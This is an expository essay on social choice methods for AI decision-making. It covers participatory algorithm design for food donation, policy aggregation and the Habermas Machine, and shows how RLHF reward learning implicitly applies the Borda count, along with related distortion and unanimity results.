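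The director of one shelter and food pantry chose his own rule over the model fitted to his answers, although the rule predicted only 76% of those answers and the model predicted 90%. He thought that a policy should follow from principles, and he didn't trust his case-by-case answers. A staff member chose the fitted model after finding that her written rule favoured poor neighbourhoods while her answers favoured short drives. For people like these two, the ranking that goes into the vote depends on how the researchers ask the questions, and there may be no single true ranking for the models to recover.

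Lee and colleagues also asked how much influence each group should have. All but one participant wanted the groups to have different weights, and the final weights are the averages of their suggestions:

| Group | Share of the vote | Models | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Receiving organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

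The rule is therefore far from anonymous, since a staff member's ranking counts about five times as much as a food pantry's. Participants defended this by saying that the staff know the whole operation, while donors have no further part in it once the food has left. Even the donors gave themselves little weight. But the weights reflect knowledge and involvement rather than need, and the people who eat the food are given none.

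For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible organisations, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. The dispatcher sees the top twelve, along with each one's score as a fraction of the maximum, its average rank in each group, and the factors on which it stands out. The dispatcher then makes the final choice. Almost all participants liked this arrangement, because a dispatcher may know things that no model includes, such as which pantry makes peach pies.

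Lee and colleagues compared the algorithm with the dispatchers by running it on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018:

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations going to the lower half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 is perfect equality, 100 is everything to one) | 68 | 42 |
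| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly, sent more of it to poor areas and shortened the drives. Choosing organisations at random would have spread it even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but without regard to need or distance.

These results come from a simulation, in which nobody had to persuade a pantry to accept a delivery or a volunteer to drive it, although the program did leave out organisations that were closed or didn't take that type of food. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of voting, because it didn't include a program that consistently applied the three staff models. Such a program might have achieved much of the same improvement, since the staff already wanted a fairer distribution, and Lee and colleagues attribute the old pattern partly to dispatchers'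 tendency to remember the organisations they had used recently.

The evidence that taking part changed people's attitudes is more direct, though it comes from interviews with a small group of volunteers. All the participants said the charity's openness to different groups made them trust the algorithm more or see it as fairer. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, but she still thought the algorithm was fair because everyone had helped to build it.

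### When the predictions are wrong

A model that gets nine answers out of ten right will still make mistakes in almost any ranking of several hundred organisations. Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count partly because of a result that Anson Kahng and several of the same researchers published in 2019. Kahng and colleagues proved that, with enough voters, the Borda count is likely to give the same result on predicted rankings as on people's true ones. They also proved that this doesn't hold for any rule that always adopts the majority ranking when there is no cycle, such as Kemeny's, Copeland's or Schulze's.

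For example, suppose that 60 people rank X just above Y, and 40 people rank Y five places above X. A model is most likely to make mistakes about actions that a person ranks close together, so suppose it reverses X and Y for 18 of the 60 and for none of the 40. Y then wins a majority vote between the two by 58 to 42, although most of the people prefer X.

| | True rankings | Predicted rankings |
|---|---|---|
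| People who prefer X to Y | 60 | 42 |
| People who prefer Y to X | 40 | 58 |
| Y's lead over X in Borda points | 140 | 176 |

The mistakes reverse the majority but not the order by Borda points. Reversing a close call changes the difference in points by only two, while each of the 40 people who put Y far ahead contributes five points in Y's favor.

This is a new argument for counting steps, because the steps only have to indicate how likely a prediction is to be right, not how much more a person values one action than another.

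The result has two limits. First, it shows only that the Borda count will probably give the same answer as it would with perfect information, so it doesn't address the objection that X should have won by 60 to 40. Second, it assumes that the models make their mistakes independently. If all 23 models leave out whether a pantry has a freezer, they may all make the same mistake about a delivery of frozen meat, and adding more voters won't correct it.

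### Ranking infinitely many policies

The systems for cars and food make one decision at a time. Many machines instead follow a policy, which specifies the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every situation. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) asked how a group could choose a policy when its members want different things.

Engineers usually describe what a person wants with a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. A program can estimate these numbers by watching the person's behavior. But like utilities measured by gambles, these numbers have no common scale between people, so Alamdari and colleagues combine preferences by voting instead of adding up rewards.

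Stakeholders cannot vote on policies directly because there are too many. One of the paper's experiments has 243 situations and six actions, which gives about 10^189 policies without randomizing and infinitely many with it. We therefore cannot count the policies that a stakeholder ranks below a given one, but we can compute what share of all feasible policies they make up. This share is the probability that she would prefer the given policy to one drawn at random. The Borda score of a policy is the sum of these shares over all stakeholders. Under approval voting, a stakeholder approves of a policy if she prefers it to at least a fixed share of the others, such as 80%, and the policy with the most approvals wins.

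For example, suppose a machine divides its time among three sites, and each of three people cares only about the time it spends at her own site. A policy is a way of dividing the time. If a person's site gets a fraction t of the time, she prefers that policy to a share 1 − (1 − t)² of all possible divisions.

| Time at the three sites | Share of policies it beats for each person | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
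| One third each | 56%, 56%, 56% | 1.67 |
| Half, half, none | 75%, 75%, 0% | 1.50 |
| All at the first site | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 |

The equal division wins the Borda count. The result of approval voting depends on the threshold. If a policy must beat half of the others to be approved, each person needs about 29% of the time, so some divisions get all three approvals. If it must beat 75% of them, each person needs half the time, so at most two can approve, and at 90% only one can. Doubling the first person's rewards changes nothing in the table, whereas a machine that added up rewards would then spend all its time at her site.

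To apply the same method to complicated policies, Alamdari and colleagues describe each policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. All feasible policies then form a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. A person's total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so a flat cut through any given policy separates the policies she likes less from those she likes more. Her share is the volume on one side of the cut, which a computer can estimate by sampling.

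They also proved that there is always a policy that every stakeholder prefers to at least 37% of the others, however many stakeholders there are and whatever they want. One of their rules, max-quantile, selects the policy for which the lowest such percentage among the stakeholders is as high as possible. Finding the winner under approval voting with a high threshold can be very hard in theory, but standard optimization software found the winners in their experiments in under ten minutes.

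In the experiments, an inspector can visit one of five warehouses at a time, and a neglected warehouse drifts from normal to risky and then to an incident. Stakeholders lose reward when an incident happens at a warehouse they care about. Alamdari and colleagues multiplied each person's losses by a random factor, found the best policy under six rules, and then measured how well everyone did on a scale from 0 for her worst policy to 1 for her best. The table gives averages over ten runs, with the Gini index here running from 0 to 1:

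| Rule | Gini index, 5 people with one warehouse each | Geometric mean | Gini index, 10 people with random lists of warehouses | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Favour the worst off | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval, 80% | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Approval, 90% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

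The rules based on shares did much better on both measures. When each stakeholder had one warehouse, adding up rewards left at least one of them with almost nothing, which is why the geometric mean is so low.

But this outcome follows partly from the experiment's design. The random factors carried no information about the stakeholders, and the final measurements removed them, so any rule whose result depended on them was bound to score poorly. If the factors had meant that an incident would kill one person's family and only inconvenience someone else, the sum should have included them. The experiment shows what happens when the scales are meaningless, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

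The shares also depend on how engineers list the actions, even if nobody's wishes change. Suppose the machine can watch the first site equally well by camera or by drone, and the engineers list these as separate actions. A policy drawn at random now spends half its time at the first site on average, so a given amount of time there beats fewer policies for the first person. The equal division still scores about 1.67, with shares of 26%, 70% and 70%. Ignoring the first site now scores 1.75, because the other two people get 87.5% each, so the Borda count picks that policy. Max-quantile instead favors her site, giving it about 53% of the time. Ranking policies by share therefore requires a way of deciding what counts as a typical policy, although it avoids the need for a common scale of reward.

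### Drafting a statement for a group

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the Habermas Machine in the journal *Science* in 2024. In this system, a language model also writes the options, whereas policies come from a list of actions that engineers write in advance. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how public discussion can lead to agreement.

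A small group receives a question about public policy, and each member writes down her opinion. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how she would rank the drafts. Schulze's method, which compares chains of majority victories, combines the predicted rankings, and the group receives the winning draft. The members then write criticisms, and the system writes new drafts that take the criticisms into account and chooses among the new drafts in the same way.

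The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. When group members compared the system's statements with ones that human mediators had written from the same opinions, they preferred the system's 56% of the time and rated the system's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. Members' views tended to move closer together during the process, which didn't happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator. An analysis of the texts found that the revised statements incorporated dissenting views while still respecting the majority's. Tessler and colleagues obtained similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

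A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, and the mediators were members of the public, not professionals. The comparison also tests the whole system, so the language model's fluent writing may explain the preference more than the voting does.

A language model that writes several drafts will often produce near-copies, which can decide the winner under the Borda count. Schulze's method is less vulnerable to near-copies, but it belongs to the family of rules that Kahng and colleagues found to be sensitive to prediction errors, and all the rankings here are predictions. The better method depends on how similar the drafts are and how accurate the predictions are, so a designer could measure both before choosing.

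### Who ranks, and what they rank

The members of these groups can criticise a draft, but they can't vote for a statement that the language model never writes. The other systems have the same difficulty in a less obvious way, because a model can predict someone's ranking of new actions only if the actions differ in ways that the earlier questions covered. The Moral Machine descriptions include gender and profession, and Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that many people would object to using these to decide who dies. Someone who thinks that gender is irrelevant can answer accordingly, but someone who wants the car to choose a probable broken leg over a probable death can't express that, because the descriptions leave out the probability and severity of injuries.

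In the food project, the factors came from the stakeholders, which is better than having the researchers invent them. But before anyone voted, the researchers made the defensible decision to leave out each organisation's type and address, because these might suggest the race, gender or age of its clients and bring out prejudice.

They also decided who would take part. The charity emailed its contacts, and the researchers accepted people roughly in the order they replied, with some attention to variety. All but one of the participants were white. The people who receive the food were not invited. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients mostly know nothing about how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so pantry and shelter staff represented their interests.

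The practical obstacle is real, but the other reason is weaker. Clients can have a view on whether a pantry should get one large donation a month or a small one every week without understanding delivery routes. Lee and colleagues say they want to include clients in future versions.

Manipulation is less worrying here than in ordinary elections. Lee and colleagues argue that a participant can hardly profit from false answers, because her model will vote on many future donations that she can't foresee. This seems right for one pantry trying to win one delivery, but less convincing for a large group with a lasting interest. If all the pantries in one district exaggerated the importance of a factor on which they score well, they could benefit without foreseeing any particular donation.

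Recent work on collective control tries to bring these earlier decisions into the vote. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), who use this term in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, list decisions that stakeholders could make while an AI system is being developed, starting with whether anyone should build it at all. Later decisions include which data to use, what to train the system to do, and whether it is good enough to release. They match several of these with known voting methods. If people disagree about how much bias is acceptable in a program that screens job applications, for instance, the group could adopt the median of their proposed limits, so that nobody can move the result far by naming an extreme figure.

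Bachmann and colleagues count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, including the general public. They accept that some groups may deserve more weight, and suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could set the weights. This is more open than leaving the decision to engineers, but someone still has to choose the council's members. A vote can't settle who may vote in it, so at some point the procedure has to rest on a law, custom or institution that people already accept.

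They also propose testing whether a finished system responds to stakeholders' preferences. They treat the system as a voting rule that takes a request and a set of stated preferences and returns an output. One test removes a stakeholder's preferences and checks whether she prefers the new output, which would be a case of the no-show paradox. Another removes everyone's preferences and checks whether a majority prefers the result. The tests need to check for influence as well as equal treatment, because a system that ignores everyone treats everyone equally. Bachmann and colleagues also suggest checking whether a group that makes up a given percentage of the stakeholders gets its way in at least that percentage of decisions over time. The averaged Moral Machine model failed this standard in Feffer and colleagues' analysis.

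Bachmann and colleagues report no trials of these proposals. Comparing every pair of outputs by hand would be slow across thousands of requests, so they expect a model to infer most of the comparisons from a few labelled examples or a written description. A system that gets a stakeholder's preferences wrong could then pass the test if the model judging its outputs gets them wrong in the same way.

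## Since 2023: The voting rule inside language-model training

Companies that train language models already combine many people's preferences, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though they usually don't call it a vote. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that when the people giving feedback disagree, the training still has to combine their preferences, and does so in a way that is hard to see and possibly flawed. Since 2023 researchers have worked out that, in the simplest case, the training amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count.

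RLHF has three steps:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices from many people.
2. The developers use the choices to fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a number.
3. They train the language model to write answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

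Here the actions are the answers, and the stakeholders are the people who compare them. Each person gives only a tiny part of a full ranking.

The second step normally uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which says that people choose answer x over answer y with probability

σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

and r is the reward. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The best rewards are those that make the recorded choices most probable. If 60% of people prefer x, the formula treats them like one wavering person who picks x 60% of the time. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical user".

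### Why the rewards follow Borda's order

Suppose we know what share of people prefer each answer to each of the others, and that the fit can give every answer any reward at all. If we raise the reward of x slightly, the formula predicts more wins for x. The logarithm of the probability of the recorded choices then changes in proportion to x's actual wins minus its predicted wins. At the best fit no small change helps, so the two must be equal for every answer:

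average share of people who prefer x to a rival z = average of σ(r(x) − r(z))

Both averages are over rivals drawn as they are in the data, and an answer compared with itself counts as a tie. The left side is x's Borda score, expressed as a share of contests won. The right side depends only on x's reward and rises with it, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

We can check this on the eleven stakeholders, five of whom rank A over B over C, four B over C over A, and two C over A over B. Only the gaps between rewards matter, so we can set C's reward to 0. If every pair comes up equally often, the fitted rewards are then 0.62 for B and 0.50 for A. The Borda count gives the same order, with 13 points for B, 12 for A and 8 for C.

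| Comparison | Actual share | Share predicted by the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 64% | 47% |
| B over C | 82% | 65% |
| C over A | 55% | 38% |

The prediction is wrong for every pair of answers, because no set of rewards can reproduce a majority cycle. But each answer's predicted shares add up to the correct total. B's actual shares are 36% against A and 82% against C, and its predicted shares are 53% and 65%. Both sets add up to 118%.

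*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell applied the result about Borda's order to RLHF. Gölz and colleagues show that, in their setting, direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, leads to the same language model as RLHF, so the result covers that method too.

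The third step can turn a small lead into a large one. In theory, the ideal trained model multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(kr), where a larger k means a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model. If the original model wrote A, B and C equally often, then with k = 1 the trained model would write B 41% of the time and A 37%. With k = 10, the figures are 77% and 22%. With k = 50, it would almost always write B, even though seven of the eleven stakeholders prefer A.

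Borda's rule tends to pick answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. That may suit an assistant serving millions of people, but Halpern and colleagues mention the standard criticism that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

### Where practice departs from Borda

The proof assumes that there are unlimited comparisons, that each answer can be given any reward, and that the data are the original choices. Real training usually violates at least one of these assumptions.

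Many developers first combine several people's choices about a pair into a single label by majority vote. This step changes the voting rule, though it looks like data cleaning. Halpern and colleagues explain that fitting the formula to these labels gives Copeland's rule. The eleven stakeholders' three actions tie under that rule, so all three rewards would be equal.

Even when the proof applies, the Borda score depends on which rivals people see, because it is an average over rivals. B does well because it beats C by 9 to 2. B gets a higher reward than A only if C makes up more than 3/11 of the answers drawn for comparison. If the language model that wrote the answers seldom produced C, A would come first, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

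This makes rewards sensitive to near-copies, as Borda elections are. Suppose the language model wrote A in two wordings, and people are equally likely to prefer either one. The four answers now get these points:

| Answer | Points against the other three |
|---|---|
| A, first wording | 17.5 |
| A, second wording | 17.5 |
| B | 17 |
| C | 14 |

The second wording of A has cut C's share of the answers from a third to a quarter, which is below 3/11. Both wordings of A now have a reward of 0.32, and B has 0.27. How many wordings of an answer appear in the data may depend more on how developers sampled and filtered the answers than on what people want.

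Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2025, which Halpern and colleagues describe. It places all possible answers in a mathematical space where similar ones are close together. Each answer in the data gets a weight equal to the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer in the data. Two wordings of A would split the weight a single wording had, so in the example B's reward returns to about 0.62 and A's to about 0.50. Procaccia and colleagues proved that, with a small added penalty on large rewards, near-copies get nearly equal rewards and barely affect the rewards of other answers.

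The guarantee requires people's preferences to change gradually across the space. That could fail for two medical answers that differ by one digit in the dose, if the space puts them close together because their wording is nearly the same. With the remedy, developers don't have to look for duplicates, but they still have to decide which answers count as similar.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

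Borda's rule always respects unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers x to y, x gets more points. A real reward model can violate unanimity because training can't set each answer's reward separately. The model has to score answers that weren't in its training data, so it uses the same internal weights for all answers.

An example adapted from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this can happen with only one reader. She cares about accuracy twice as much as about detail. The reward model also scores an answer by a weighted sum of its detail and accuracy, but the squares of the two weights must add up to 1, so a larger weight on one means a smaller weight on the other.

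| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Reader's utility | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The reader prefers P to R and R to Q. P differs from the other two mainly in detail, and the fit improves most when the model confidently predicts that the reader prefers P to each of them, so the model puts nearly all its weight on detail. Q and R are so close that getting their order right hardly improves the fit. The model therefore ranks Q above R, although the only person it learned from prefers R.

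This can happen even if nobody imposes a limit on the weights. When people disagree, the recorded choices go both ways, and confident predictions fit them poorly because they make the opposite choices very improbable. Disagreement therefore limits the weights. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) used this effect in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* to prove that a reward model built from a weighted sum of known features can reverse a unanimous preference. In their example, two groups of people disagree about 14 of the 15 possible pairs of six answers, and the model gets the one pair they agree on wrong.

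Replacing people's choices with majority labels doesn't help. Ge and colleagues proved that every weighted-sum rule of this kind fails unanimity if it uses only the direction of each majority. They also designed a rule that respects unanimity and follows the majority ranking whenever a weighted sum can reproduce it, but it works by comparing rankings and doesn't fit easily into how engineers train models.

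Hollender and Kraiczy found that more flexible reward models can also fail, both polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with limits on their weights. They restored unanimity for weighted sums by changing the data so that comparisons were spread evenly over all directions in the space of features and the two answers in each comparison were always equally far apart. This condition is idealized, but it suggests that choosing which answers people compare could matter as much as choosing the formula.

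These are existence proofs, so they don't show how often a large reward model makes this mistake. Thousands of people rarely all agree, so the mistake is a fairly minor worry when they are the voters. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that it matters more in constitutional AI, where developers train a model with written principles. If we treat each principle as a voter, there may be only three, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. One answer could then be better than another on all three and still get a lower reward.

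### A lottery over answers

Rewards put answers in a single order, so when majority preferences form a cycle, that order must go against at least one of them. A maximal lottery instead gives each answer a probability, chosen so that no other lottery beats it on average in majority comparisons. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea, and Peter Fishburn developed it systematically in 1984.

For a three-way cycle, each action's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Among the eleven stakeholders, B beats C by 7 votes, C beats A by 1, and A beats B by 3. The lottery therefore picks A with probability 7/11, B with 1/11 and C with 3/11. We can check it against each action:

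| Rival | Margin when the lottery picks A | When it picks B | When it picks C | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −3 | +1 | (0 × 7 − 3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/11 = 0 |
| B | +3 | 0 | −7 | (3 × 7 + 0 × 1 − 7 × 3)/11 = 0 |
| C | −1 | +7 | 0 | (−1 × 7 + 7 × 1 + 0 × 3)/11 = 0 |

No action beats the lottery, so no mixture of actions does either. But the lottery is three times as likely to pick C as B, and nine of the eleven stakeholders prefer B to C. C gets its probability because it beats A, the most likely choice, while B loses to A. Someone who thinks a nine-to-two preference should count for more won't find this a natural compromise.

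Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues presented in 2024, applies the same idea to training. It uses a model that takes two answers and predicts what share of people would prefer the first, instead of a reward for each answer. The language model then trains against versions of itself. The aim is a model whose answers people prefer to any other model's at least half the time, on average. For a single prompt, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, such a model is a maximal lottery.

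Random choice is awkward for a spacecraft's flight path, but language models already choose their words partly at random. Conitzer and colleagues argue that a lottery may also be fairer on controversial questions, because any fixed answer leaves out something that matters to one side. But a user who asks once still sees only one answer. Conitzer and colleagues also suggest rules that pick several answers, which the model could combine into a list.

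A maximal lottery doesn't generally give minorities a share of the probability. If one answer beats every other by 51 to 49, it gets all of it. The lottery randomizes when majority preferences form a cycle, not whenever people disagree. Because a narrow majority is enough to win, the lottery also has limited resistance to near-copies. Adding an exact copy of an answer doesn't change the other answers' probabilities, but a slightly reworded answer that beats every other by a tiny margin can take all the probability.

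Ordinary RLHF can come closer to giving each person a share, according to Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. If people answer without randomness and a system uses the fitted percentages to choose between two answers at a time, each person's average utility is the same as if a randomly chosen person had made every choice. In the example of the eleven stakeholders, this is because the fitted percentages give each answer the right total number of wins, and a stakeholder's utility, added over the three contests, depends only on those totals. The result no longer holds if developers push the language model further towards the highest reward, as they usually do.

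### Strength from inconsistent answers

A single comparison shows which option a person prefers, but not how strongly. The Bradley–Terry formula gives each option a score and bases the gap between two scores on how often people choose one option over the other. If people choose x over y 60% of the time, the gap is 0.41, and if they do so 95% of the time, it is 2.94.

This may be reasonable when the same person makes all the choices. Someone who prefers x to y will sometimes pick y, but less often the stronger her preference is. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person behaves this way, choosing x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). Her utilities u lie between 0 and 1, and a larger β means that everyone chooses more consistently.

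Under this assumption, votes partly reflect how strongly people care. In the earlier example, 51 people have almost no preference between X and Y, 49 care only about Y, and an ordinary majority vote picks X. If β is 5, the 51 choose almost at random and the 49 choose Y 99.3% of the time, so Y wins about 74% of the comparisons.

However, σ flattens at both ends, so very strong preferences count for too little. Suppose β is 10, and 9% of people value answer F at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 91% value F at 0 and every other answer at 0.02. F's supporters nearly always choose it, and everyone else chooses it slightly less than half the time, so F wins almost exactly half its contests. Contests between the other answers are also even, because nobody prefers one of them to another. The data therefore give almost no reason to favour F, although its average utility is about five times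 that of any other answer.

Pooling people's choices also loses information. If half the population strongly prefers x and half strongly prefers y, the choices split 50–50, just as they would if nobody cared. The fitted gap is zero in both cases, but the first group might need a compromise and the second doesn't.

### How much utility can training lose?

Gölz and colleagues used distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable utility and the utility that a method delivers, to measure these losses. The following figures come from their formulas for training with unlimited comparisons and no penalty for drifting:

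| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning's guarantee | Upper limit on the loss from reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When there are many answers and each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a worst case lower than the figures in the third column. For reward learning, the true worst case is between roughly β and β²/4 when β is large.

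Unlike the limits for ordinary ranked ballots, these limits do not grow with the number of answers. They grow with β, because people who choose more consistently reveal less about how much they care. If everyone always picked the answer she preferred, however slightly, the data would show only which answer each person liked more, and the guarantee would disappear.

The proof for Nash learning is short. A person's chance of choosing x over y exceeds one half by at most

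(β/4) × u(x) − (σ(β) − 1/2) × u(y)

The Nash-trained model wins at least half its comparisons with the best possible model, so the average of this expression can't be negative when x comes from the Nash-trained model and y from the best one. The best model's average utility is therefore at most (β/4)/(σ(β) − 1/2) times the Nash-trained model's. With β = 10, this factor is about 2.5/0.5, or 5.

Adding the penalty for drifting leaves this guarantee intact, if we compare the trained model only with models equally close to the original. Reward learning can then do much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that its loss can grow exponentially with β, using a case with three answers, K, L and M. Here is a version with β = 10:

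| | Utility of K | Utility of L | Utility of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 people in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 person in 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Suppose M appears in the comparisons 2,000 times as often as K or L, so the rewards of K and L depend mainly on how often they beat M. Both nearly always lose, but L loses slightly less often because its one supporter always chooses it over M, so L gets a higher reward than K. This would do no harm if the trained model could write M, which has the highest reward. But suppose the original model hardly ever writes M and the penalty keeps M rare. Training then shifts nearly all the probability to L, which has a hundredth of K's average utility. Nash learning compares K and L directly and would favour K.

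The example depends on a large mismatch, since M is very common in the comparisons but very rare in the model's own writing. In 2026 Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argued in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch, not RLHF itself, causes the exponential loss. They analysed a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. In what they call a representative range of penalties, its loss grows roughly in proportion to β times the size of the mismatch, measured on a logarithmic scale. With no mismatch, the loss grows in proportion to β, which matches the best possible method up to a constant factor. Gölz and colleagues had left the no-mismatch case open.

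So the two papers are compatible, though their titles suggest a dispute. In practice, it is safer to collect comparisons of answers written by the model that is about to be trained, or by one very like it, than to reuse comparisons of a different model's answers. With β = 10, even the best possible guarantee allows a loss of four fifths of the achievable utility, so "decent" is a fair word for a method that is optimal up to a constant.

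All of these bounds depend on comparing how strongly people care, because they put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and use the same β for everyone. A utilitarian who accepts them also has to accept, as in the Moral Machine system, that more consistent answers are a sign of caring more strongly.

### Asking the same person twice

Two choices from each person can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose each person sees two pairs of answers, each with a short answer and a long one. In the divided population, half of the people strongly prefer short answers and half strongly prefer long ones, while in the indifferent population nobody cares about length.

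| Choices in the two comparisons | Divided population | Indifferent population |
|---|---|---|
| Short, short | 50% | 25% |
| Short, then long | 0% | 25% |
| Long, then short | 0% | 25% |
| Long, long | 50% | 25% |

Each comparison splits 50–50 in both populations, so developers can tell the populations apart only if they record which choices came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that two groups of researchers generalized this. When utilities are weighted sums of known features, and under some mild further conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify how preferences are distributed across the population. One group assumed that people choose with Bradley–Terry randomness, and the other that they always choose what they prefer. A third group found that asking people to pick the best of three answers can provide similar information.

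That would let developers pursue goals other than the highest total utility. For example, one answer might give everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but the product of utilities is higher for the first answer. No method based on a single comparison per person can reliably achieve such a goal. Developers could also use the information to fit a separate reward model for each kind of person, instead of averaging everyone into one.

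Two comparisons cost little more than one, so this looks like the cheapest improvement available. But the only common unit it provides for comparing people is the size of their random errors.

Developers can also try to infer how strongly people prefer an answer from information they already have. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) uses relative differences in signals such as how long someone takes to choose and how much different people agree. The paper describes both signals as noisy and liable to reflect things other than strength of preference. A slow choice may mean that the answers are nearly equal, or just that they are long. Agreement can also mislead, because everyone may slightly prefer the same answer.

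### What is known about trained models

The theorems about Borda scores and distortion cover a single prompt and usually assume unlimited data and perfect training. A real reward model learns from a few comparisons on each of many prompts and predicts the rest, and its errors on unfamiliar answers may matter more than its voting rule.

RLHF has worked well in practice, particularly on tasks where people mostly agree and nearly every sensible rule picks the same answer. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer a more specific explanation in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They prove that RLHF follows majorities and finds the Condorcet winner under certain conditions on people's preferences, and they say that real tasks often meet these conditions. The simplest case is a population that a single Bradley–Terry model describes exactly, because its majorities can't form a cycle, as in the Moral Machine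 theorem. Success on summaries or coding is poor evidence about whether preferences on contested moral or political questions also meet the conditions.

There is some evidence that the third step narrows what models write. Halpern and colleagues cite studies in which training towards a reward reduced the variety of answers and amplified majority views. We would expect this from a formula that multiplies small differences in reward, but we can't tell from these findings whether the lost answers had much utility or whether a different voting rule would have kept them.

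Gölz and colleagues extend their argument to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models and a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the models. They conclude that the top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than another model. They also warn that the ranking depends on which models the site pairs, and it shows new and highly ranked models more often. Both conclusions follow from the theorems and don't establish that the actual ranking is badly wrong.

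Checking this would require users' utilities on a common scale, which the comparisons don't provide. An easier test would be to keep the votes fixed and recompute the ranking with maximal lotteries or Copeland's rule. If the same model came first each time, the choice of rule would matter little in that case, though all the rules could still fail to reflect how much a small group of users cared.
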